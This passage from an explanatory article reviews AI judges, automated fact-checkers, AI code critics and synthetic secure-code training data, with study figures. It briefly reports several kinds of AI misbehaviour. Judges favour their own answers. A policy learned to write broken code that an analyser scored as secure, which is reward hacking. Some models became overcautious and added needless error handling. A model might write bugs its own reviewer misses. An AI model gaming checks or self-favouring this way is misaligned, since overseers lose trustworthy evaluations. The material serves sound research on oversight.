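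Sharma and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher brings the student close to the 80th percentile. If the student instead learns only from comparisons between its own answers, it improves but stays well below that level, because it rarely produces very good answers for the judge to prefer. Preference learning could overtake imitation if the student sometimes produced answers better than the teacher's.

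Imitation can also take less compute. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, which is one reason RLHF uses comparisons. For a language model, comparing two answers may take more compute than writing one, because the judge has to process the prompt and both answers.

No people judged the results, and the test may have helped both methods. GPT-4 supplied the preferences and scored the test answers using the same instructions, which should have favoured preference training, as Sharma and colleagues point out. But GPT-4 may also score answers higher when they resemble its own, which would have favoured the models that imitated it. Repeating the experiment with Claude doesn't settle this, because Claude then both wrote and judged the answers.

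Even if the finding is right, it applies only where a stronger teacher exists. A laboratory training the most capable model has no better model to imitate, but it may still be able to judge answers that nobody can write on request. The experiment by Lee and colleagues in which the judge and policy were identical is closer to that situation, since no stronger model contributed to the training.

### Where judges and people disagree

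Early studies found that AI judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. In the sample that Cui and colleagues checked, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 54.7% to 58.1% of the time. Verdicts could be a win, a tie or a loss, so guessing would have given 33%. Lee and colleagues reported 78.0% agreement between the AI judge and people on summaries, compared with an earlier estimate of 73% to 77% between people. That comparison favours the judge, because they had kept only pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident.

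*Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that the early studies had already found that the order of the answers, their length and whether the judge had written one of them influenced its judgments.

The effect of answer order is the easiest of these to correct, by averaging the judge's results over both orders. When Lee and colleagues swapped the answers, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first, and the smallest did so in 56%, nearly always the second. Some reward models have the same problem. Cui and colleagues found one that picked the human-preferred answer 72.0% of the time when that answer came first and 38.8% when it came second.

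Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer is sometimes better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, then rank all the answers without seeing which model had written each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after adjusting for which model had written it. Some of that rise may be deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

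Their main subject was judges' preference for their own output. Counting how often a judge puts its own answer first doesn't measure this, because the answer may really be the best. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also put Opus first by a wide margin. Ansari and colleagues instead compared the rankings that different judges gave to the same answer:

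$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k \;-\; r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is the rank that model $j$ gives its own answer, and the first term is the average rank that the seven other judges give it. A positive $D$ means that model $j$ ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Correcting for order did not change the overall figure. Removing the grading criteria hardly changed it, and revealing which model had written each answer lowered it by less than a tenth of a place. The judges therefore seem to favour their own answers even without being told who wrote them. They may be responding to familiar style or reasoning. *Beyond the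 Surface* (2025) found that the bias depends partly on the style of the answers and on the data used in the judge's later training, which would fit this explanation.

Since the other judges were also language models, these results show that judges disagree in ways that favor themselves, but not which of them is right. The doctors' review that could help settle this was still incomplete.

Models may often prefer their own answers simply because they find judging difficult. A model that gets a maths problem wrong is likely to struggle to see why another answer is right, and so may choose its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of matching ability as stand-ins, and nearly all the measured self-preference disappeared on a set of maths problems. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, though, a significant preference remained in 7 of the 11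 models tested. The cause matters less for training than for understanding the models, because the judge rewards a wrong answer in either case.

The harm self-preference does in training depends on where the competing answers come from. GPT-4, UltraFeedback's judge, was also one of the 17 models that answered its prompts, so it judged its own work on roughly a quarter of them. GPT models received the highest average ratings for all four qualities. They were probably the best models in the pool, but any favouritism would also have taught the policy to write like GPT-4. If every answer comes from the policy and the judge is a copy of it, the judge can't favour its own model over another, though it can still reward the answers that seem most familiar.

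Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A panel dilutes any one model's preference for itself, but probably not a preference that its members share. Ansari and colleagues' own length results, for example, came from all eight judges together, and *Who Judges Matters* cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them. A panel also wouldn't reliably catch a false claim that all its members rate as true.

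## 2023 to 2024: preference labels from automatic fact-checking

When GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's answers for truthfulness, it usually had to rely on its own knowledge. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured how inaccurate such a judge can be. ChatGPT wrote biographies and then judged whether each claim in them was true. It rated 90% of the claims true, but human fact-checkers working from Wikipedia found support for only 58%. When ChatGPT could first read passages from the person's Wikipedia article, its estimate fell to 65%.

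Automatic fact-checkers therefore give the judge model evidence to use, so it no longer needs to have learned the answer in training. The check is only partly external, because a model still determines whether the evidence supports a claim.

### How FActScore turns an answer into a percentage

Long answers usually mix true and false claims, and 40% of ChatGPT's individual sentences contained both supported and unsupported information. FActScore therefore first has a language model split each sentence into atomic claims, each with one piece of information. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904" becomes four claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won the physics prize, and she won it in 1904.

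A search program then retrieves the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia article, and a judge reads them and marks each claim true or false. The final score is the answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$, $C$ is the source, and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Curie won the prize in 1903, so the sentence above scores 75%.

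Min and colleagues tested the automatic scores by paying freelancers to check biographies of 183 people by hand. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. For each system, at least one version of the automatic checker came within two percentage points of the human figure.

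That accuracy applies to averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. The checkers were less reliable on single claims. The checker that was best at finding unsupported claims had an F1 score of 66% to 88%, depending on which system had written the biographies. (F1 combines the share of unsupported claims that a checker catches with the share of the claims it flags that are actually unsupported.) On a more varied set of 678 claims by language models, *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found that the best checker had an F1 score of only 63% for identifying false claims, even with outside evidence. Errors are less likely to cancel out in training, because a preference pair compares just two answers with a few dozen claims each.

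Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also raise its precision by writing less or refusing more often, since an answer with one safe fact scores 100%. Precision also measures support in Wikipedia, which isn't quite the same as truth. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found that 3 were correct but missing from Wikipedia.

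### SAFE and the paid annotators

In 2024 Google DeepMind replaced the fixed Wikipedia article with web search in SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a language model splits the answer into claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and judges whether the results support it. A claim like "she won it in 1904" is hard to search for without knowing what "she" and "it" refer to, so before searching, SAFE has a model rewrite each claim to make sense by itself. Another step discards claims irrelevant to the question.

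SAFE's developers also tried to close the loophole in precision by rewarding answers for having enough correct claims. Their measure, F1@K, combines precision $P$ with a simple form of recall:

$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

$S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number needed for a complete answer. If $K$ is 20, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 90% but a recall of 45%, so its F1@K is 0.60. An answer with 21 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 70% and full recall, so its F1@K is 0.82. The longer answer therefore ranks higher on F1@K despite its nine unsupported claims, although it would rank lower on precision alone.

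SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 cases where it and human raters disagreed about whether a claim was supported, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. The developers described this kind of performance as superhuman, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

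The raters were probably somewhat better than that. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that SAFE's evaluation used only FActScore's biographies, so the human labels presumably came from the freelancers Min and colleagues hired. Those freelancers listed fact-checking among their skills, passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. But they were not established experts, and a comparison with professional fact-checkers would have been a harder test. They were also told to check claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may therefore be true claims that Wikipedia omits and that the freelancers correctly marked as unsupported.

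The result is evidence that an AI judge can be more accurate than typical paid raters, which is the second of the four meanings of "beyond human judgement". It doesn't extend to claims that nobody can check, because somebody had to decide who was right in the 100 disputes.

Automatic fact-checking was also cheaper than human checking, which cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography, but the saving depended on the system. *Factcheck-Bench* puts the cost at $0.30 to $0.50 or more per answer. Song and colleagues paid about $2.60 per answer ($1,038 for 400 answers) to use their own method, before they trained small open models to do the work. Both prices are far higher than that of an ordinary AI preference label, which costs a fraction of a cent.

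### VeriScore and claims that nobody can look up

FActScore and SAFE are designed to check everything in an answer, which suits biographies but works poorly for most other writing. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, so a single fact counted several times. In a small test, SAFE's relevance step removed 11% of the claims, but more than half of those were relevant.

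The VeriScore method extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single real-world event or state in enough detail to identify it. The model that extracts them sees the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns such as "she" with names without a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VeriScore found about 3 claims per 100 sentences in short stories, compared with 231 per 100 in continuations of non-fiction books.

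VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and shows a judge up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims in the same way. The search results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. The researchers looked further into 15 of the undecided claims, confirming one and finding weak evidence against another.

VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, so a low score can mean that an answer contains falsehoods or that it contains claims a search engine can't settle. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which may well be true. Causal claims are particularly hard to verify. A search can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and had a reputation as a great martial artist, but those facts don't establish that the victory "solidified" his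 reputation.

These systems are better suited to checking the false sentence in the login answer, that a site can decrypt a hash, because any encyclopedia article on hash functions would contradict it. The sentence before it, that the database stores passwords as SHA-256 hashes, is true, but the evidence is in the code, not on the web.

### Training on the scores

Developers could now rank answers by factual precision and train on the ranking. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this without human labels in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to generate ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions, then scored every response with FActScore. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, they labeled the one with higher precision as preferred, and they trained on these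 pairs with DPO.

Another version needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics?", and Llama answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one, so if 1903 was the most common answer and came up 14 times, the claim scored 70%. A response's score was the average of its claims' scores. The idea is that a model tends to repeat the same answer when it knows something and to vary its answers when it is guessing.

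This score measures how consistent the model's answers on a subject are, not whether the particular claim is correct. The biography would still have scored 70% if it had given the year as 1904, and a mistake that the model makes every time scores 100%.

The table shows Llama 2's results on people and conditions that were not in the training data. The counts are averages per answer.

| Training | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Precision | Medical answers: right / wrong claims | Precision |
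|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat model, trained on human preferences | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, ranked by FActScore | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training on FActScore's rankings cut the share of wrong claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with the chat model. It also produced more right claims than imitation alone, so the model had not just learned to write less. Ranking by confidence worked nearly as well for biographies, but with the older Llama 1 it raised the share of right claims in medical answers only from 63.0% to 64.2%.

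Because Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to produce the labels and to measure the result, they also paid people to count errors using the relevant Wikipedia article. By these human counts, the precision of Llama 1's biographies rose from 58% to 85% and that of its medical answers from 66% to 84%. This confirmed the improvement, at least when judged against Wikipedia. But each model learned only one narrow task, and the researchers did not test whether it could still follow other instructions.

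### Why better facts can produce a worse model

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a general assistant more truthful. They first found that training a model on more accurate biographies could make its own biographies less accurate. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had a FActScore of 39.1 when writing biographies unaided and 55.4 when it could consult retrieved documents. After training on the document-based biographies, the model scored 35.7 without documents, compared with 37.9 after training on the biographies it had written unaided.

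The difference was much larger with DPO. Ranking the model's own biographies by FActScore, as Tian and colleagues had done, raised the score to 41.6. Using the document-based biographies as the better answers and the model's own as the worse ones lowered it to 23.5, with 35 wrong claims per biography instead of 22.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts in the document-based biographies that the model didn't know. Training on the biographies encouraged the model to state unfamiliar details, which it had to make up when it didn't have the documents. Ordinary alignment training can do the same, because human-written sample answers also contain facts new to the model. They also attribute the errors to the judges' preference for long answers, which give a model more opportunities to be wrong.

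Results from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fit this account. Training the model to imitate human answers lowered its FActScore from 53.1 to 44.7, and preference training for instruction following lowered it further, to 42.3. But the effects of unfamiliar facts and of length are hard to separate here. The model wrote about 29 claims per biography before this training and 48 after imitating human answers, and Min and colleagues had found that later claims in a biography are less accurate.

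FLAME changes both training stages. The model first sorts prompts by whether answering them requires factual knowledge. For example, a request for a history of coffee counts as factual, but a request for a story about a pig on the moon does not. Of 3,200 prompts with human-written answers, 1,013 were factual. The model learned from its own answers to those, generated before any alignment training, and from the human answers to the rest.

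In the DPO stage, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them for instruction following. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair. For factual prompts, a fact-checker that retrieved Wikipedia passages also scored the answers, and the most and least accurate formed a second pair. The researchers discarded this second pair if its answers had very different instruction-following grades. Keeping the pairs separate avoids averaging scores for instruction following and accuracy, as UltraFeedback does.

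Lin and colleagues reported that FLAME achieved a FActScore of 47.9 for biographies, 5.6 points above ordinary training. GPT-4 preferred FLAME's answers to general instructions 51.2% of the time, which suggested that the gain had not reduced helpfulness. When the researchers trained the ordinary model on only the factual pairs, its win rate was 40.8%, so the instruction-following pairs were needed to maintain helpfulness.

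The improvement was modest even on these figures. More than half the claims in FLAME's biographies were still unsupported, and its score was still below the model's 53.1 before alignment. The fact-checker used to choose the pairs was also crude. Rankings of answers by its error counts had a correlation of only 0.34 with rankings by human error counts, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In the first independent reproduction, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained FLAME and four other methods, but not that of Tian and colleagues. It confirmed that FLAME improves factuality, but not that it does so without reducing helpfulness. FLAME and the method of Tian and colleagues both checked answers before training began. Online reinforcement learning checks them during training, so it needed a much faster fact-checker than VeriScore, which took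 about two minutes per answer according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026).

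## 2024 to 2025: AI critics for bugs and synthetic pairs for secure code

To judge whether a login function lets intruders in, a rater has to work through the code line by line or attack the program, because the answer isn't in an encyclopedia. OpenAI had already trained models to criticise summaries, and in June 2024 it reported doing the same for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reads a request and ChatGPT's answer, quotes parts of the code and explains what is wrong with each.

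In one example, a user wanted a Python function that would open files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly identified that a folder with a similar name would pass this check, as `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` would. The same critique also listed as a flaw that the function could only read files, although the user hadn't asked for it to write to them.

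### Training a critic on planted bugs

Raters can't tell that a critique has missed a bug if they can't find the bug themselves, so McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant the bugs. A contractor added a subtle error to code written by ChatGPT, then described the error as if reporting it in a code review. For instance, a function meant to create several separate lists might return the same list several times, so that changing one would change them all. The contractor also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

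The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques and their own description of the bug. A reward model was trained on these rankings, and the critic was trained against it with PPO. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse, probably because raters disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to look for.

The human reviewers were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper shows the shares only in a chart, without exact figures. Raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time.

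This is direct evidence for the second claim in the first section, that an AI judge can be more accurate than typical paid raters. But McAleese and colleagues thought the gap arose mainly because contractors wrote shorter reviews, and less because they didn't know particular Python libraries or because the bugs were difficult. A longer list of objections is more likely to include the right one, but also false ones. Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems and ChatGPT the most, with CriticGPT in between.

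In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. The edited critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the unassisted contractors' 62.8% of the time.

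### Trading missed bugs against false alarms

Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. Its comments were more often right, but it could miss more than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues corrected this with a search over possible critiques. The program forces the critic to quote a piece of the code, which it then has to comment on, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and makes the critic quote something else in each. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

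$$r(x,y,c) + \lambda\, n(c)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$ of answer $y$, $n$ is the number of passages it quotes, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each one. Suppose that a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with four comments scores 1.1. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.5, but with $\lambda$ at 0.3 the long one wins by 2.3 to 2.1. A developer can therefore choose between missing more bugs and raising more false alarms without retraining the critic. In the main experiments, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

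Nobody knew which setting would produce the best training labels, because testing each one meant collecting new labels and training a new policy, which was too expensive. The researchers never trained a policy on critic-assisted labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce consistent errors of their own.

### How natural were the planted bugs?

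The bugs that contractors planted were harder for people to find than ChatGPT's own, more severe on average, and chosen to fool an AI critic. CriticGPT learned to look for such bugs and, when run without the search, ignored many kinds that contractors rarely planted. Separately, *BugPilot* (2025) found that models learning to repair code did 2% better with half as many examples when the bugs had arisen by accident during development than when someone had inserted them on purpose.

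The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear error. CriticGPT's 62.8% on these was well below its result on planted bugs. This test has the opposite bias, because a person had already caught every bug in it. Neither set contained natural bugs that human raters miss, which matter most for oversight.

Two smaller experiments came closer. In the first, CriticGPT critiqued answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second rater reviewed the "flawless" answers without critiques, they marked down only 6% as severely. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24%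 covers only answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a false objection.

The second experiment had a better standard of correctness, the official tests for a hard programming-contest problem. Contractors saw two solutions, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. Critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computing power for the task, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct solution, while the critic got only one. The experiment used an early version of the critic, without the search, but it was the test most like supervising a model at the limit of its ability.

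### Automated review at the laboratories

OpenAI said in its announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that it was starting to build such critics into its labelling process. Since then, it has written in most detail about a tool for programmers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that checks every pull request at OpenAI. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which a colleague normally reads before it goes in. CriticGPT was given one short piece of code, but this reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it find more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

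The developers gave up some recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds, to improve precision, the share of its comments that are correct. Programmers stop reading a tool that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

$$P(\text{correct})\, C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\, C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

If catching a bug early saves a programmer an hour, checking an AI critic's comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, then a comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average. A comment with a 10% chance of being right wastes eight minutes on average.

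When the reviewer's verdict serves as a training reward, no programmer has to read the false alarms, so OpenAI prefers a reviewer that catches as many mistakes as possible. Trębacz and colleagues therefore keep this reviewer separate from the one programmers use. They also worry that a policy trained on rewards from the programmers' reviewer could learn overcautious habits that make its code harder to review.

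By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's own programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues took the similar rates as a sign that the model had not learned to write errors that its own review would miss, but they acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this.

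Anthropic followed in March 2026 with a more expensive system, in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and try to rule out false alarms before reporting them. A person still has to approve each change. According to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the actual error rate may be higher because they may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

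*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people.

None of these figures shows how many bugs the reviewers miss. Measuring that requires code with known bugs, and researchers can now find naturally occurring ones in the history of software projects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) collected 1,000 bug-introducing pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which were discovered later. An agent using Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall, in its five most important comments on each pull request.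 Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, had found 47.7%.

The 64.2% result partly addresses the gap in the CriticGPT study because it was measured on natural bugs that human reviewers had let through. However, it includes only bugs that someone eventually found. Results were up to 25.5% lower on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project to detect. Some agents also relied on misleading code comments or change descriptions.

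A similar test with smaller and older models had much lower scores. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine systems detected about a third of the known bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected only 8.1%, even though AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A reviewer can therefore be popular with programmers and still miss most of the serious errors, so how often they act on its comments is limited evidence of how well it finds bugs.

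### ProSec: making a model write the bug and the repair

A reviewer catches security weaknesses after a model has written them, whereas training can make the model write fewer. This training needs pairs of secure and insecure answers to the same request, which are scarce. A search of 145 million GitHub code changes for SafeCoder, an earlier method, yielded 465 usable examples. Ordinary programming exercises don't help much because only about 0.7% of them lead a model to write a recognisable weakness.

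Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, generate the missing data from the CWE catalogue:

1. A general-purpose model reads a CWE entry and lists situations in which the weakness tends to occur. It works one of them into an ordinary programming task, so that a task about formatting text might become one about displaying visitors' comments on a web page.
2. The model that is to be trained attempts the new task several times. A static analyser, which looks for weaknesses without running the code, picks out the insecure attempts.
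3. The same model receives its insecure code with a note on what is wrong and repairs it. The analyser keeps the repairs in which it finds no weakness.
4. The repaired code becomes the better answer in a preference pair, and the insecure code becomes the worse one.

For the login function, the worse answer would paste the username into the query, and the better one would use question marks as placeholders for it. The method doesn't need a stronger model to show how to write secure code, because the policy can often repair a weakness once told about it, even if it doesn't avoid the weakness unprompted. Training teaches it to avoid the weakness without the hint. The preference label for the safer answer comes from the analyser rather than from a model's opinion.

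If a function that cleans up user input appears only in the better answers, a policy trained on these pairs alone may start to use it everywhere, including where it breaks the program. Xu and colleagues therefore add pairs for the original, harmless task in which the model's normal code is the better answer and the security repair is the worse one.

They train with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model:

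$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the better answer's score should exceed the worse one's.

The table shows the results for two small models. "Insecure" is the percentage of answers with a detected security weakness on tasks where one is likely. "Working" is the percentage of first attempts that pass the tests in HumanEval and MXEval, two sets of ordinary programming problems.

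| Model and training data | Insecure | Working, HumanEval | Working, MXEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no security training | 50.6 | 32.4 | 40.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder | 44.7 | 28.9 | 41.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, ProSec | 33.5 | 34.2 | 44.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B, no security training | 52.0 | 24.9 | 34.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 40.3 | 27.8 | 35.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 26.0 | 29.0 | 39.9 |

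ProSec produced a more secure model than SafeCoder even when trained on a random subset as small as SafeCoder's dataset, so its advantage is not just due to having more data. The pairs for harmless tasks were essential for keeping the model useful. When Xu and colleagues used only a tenth of them, the share of insecure answers dropped to about 6%, which would have made this model the best by the analyser's results alone, but the share of working programs fell from 42.8% to 15.3%.

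Another option is to leave the model as it is, run the analyser on everything it writes and ask for repairs. With up to five attempts per task, this left 26.3% of answers insecure, about the same as ProSec's 25.0% on the same sample. Ten attempts lowered the figure to 19.4%, but users would have to wait for the repairs every time.

### DiSCo: training on the tokens that matter

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) uses a stronger model, GPT-4o, to generate pairs of insecure and secure code. The researchers combined 534 descriptions of security problems with 75 Python libraries in which such problems are common. For each of 10,000 combinations, GPT-4o wrote a programming task, an insecure solution, a secure solution and an explanation of the difference. The resulting dataset, DiSCo, covers 431 CWE categories.

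Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, found problems in 37.4% of the solutions GPT-4o had supplied as secure. After GPT-4o revised its code once using the analysers' reports, the figure fell to 12.7%. Two more rounds lowered it to 9.4%, but GPT-4o began to overcomplicate the programs, and a model trained on them wrote code that was slightly less secure and worked less often.

The study's other contribution is a change to the loss. A secure program and its insecure twin are often almost identical. In the login function, the only lines that need to change are those that build the query and send it to the database. SimPO and DPO compare whole answers, so, the researchers argue, the many tokens that have nothing to do with security dilute the signal from the few that do. Their method, localized preference optimization, first runs a standard program for comparing texts to find the tokens that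 differ. With $M_w$ and $M_l$ as the positions of those tokens in the better and worse answers, the comparison becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\sum_{t \in M_w} \log \pi(y_{w,t}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\sum_{t \in M_l} \log \pi(y_{l,t})$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{t \notin M_w} \log \pi(y_{w,t})$$

Each probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, trains the model to imitate the rest of the secure answer. The researchers found that without this term, the policy learned to write code that was incoherent or did not parse. An analyser can misclassify such code as secure, so this is reward hacking against an external check.

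The results below are for StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters. "Insecure" is the percentage of usable answers with at least one security flaw on SecurityEval, a set of security-sensitive tasks. "Working" is again the percentage of first attempts that pass the tests on ordinary problems.

| Training | Insecure | Working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Imitating DiSCo's secure answers | 31.6 | 38.2 |
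| SimPO on whole answers | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| Localized preference optimization | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| The same, without the imitation term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| The same, without the security explanations | 12.2 | 18.8 |

Preference training on whole answers did no better than imitation here, and DPO did no better than SimPO. Concentrating the loss on the tokens that differed between the paired answers removed almost two-thirds of the remaining insecure answers. The method also helped with unfamiliar weaknesses. When the researchers removed every CWE category in the tests from the training data, 16.6% of answers were insecure, compared with 56.3% for the untrained model.

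StarCoder2 even did better on this measure than its teacher model, GPT-4o, which gave insecure answers 53.2% of the time when the prompt asked for secure code. GPT-4o was still much better at ordinary programming problems, solving 87.7% of them. The training data came from GPT-4o, but the security descriptions and the analysers supplied information that GPT-4o did not use unprompted.

Other models lost more of their ability to write working programs. With Mistral-7B, localized training cut insecure answers from 27.4% after imitation to 14.7%, but working programs fell from 37.1% to 28.7%, only slightly above the rate before any training. The researchers found that some models had added needless error handling or avoided simple functions from libraries they treated as risky. SQL injection, the flaw in the login function, was an exception among the common weaknesses, because SafeCoder eliminated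 it from StarCoder2's answers and localized training did not.

Both methods use static analysis to choose or correct the training data and again to measure the result, so a weakness that the analyser has no rule for can go unnoticed throughout. They also test whether code is secure on one set of tasks and whether it works on another, so a model could score well on both while its answers to the security tasks did nothing useful. Detecting this requires testing security and function on the same tasks, which some researchers were already doing by 2025.

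## 2025 to 2026: checklists and rubrics for following instructions

Many requests contain several requirements, and a single grade does not show which ones the answer met. UltraFeedback graded instruction following separately from truthfulness, but it used the same scale for every prompt and gave one score for all the instructions in a prompt. GPT-4 had to infer what each prompt required and how much each part mattered.

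Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, give an example of an AI judge failing to distinguish a good answer from a bad one. A user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One answer was a correct translation, and the other was a jumble of broken Spanish, stray English and Chinese characters. The judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, gave both answers 100 out of 100. The same judge then graded them on two narrower questions, whether the text was in Spanish and whether it translated the sentence accurately and completely. The correct answer scored 95 and the jumble scored 0.

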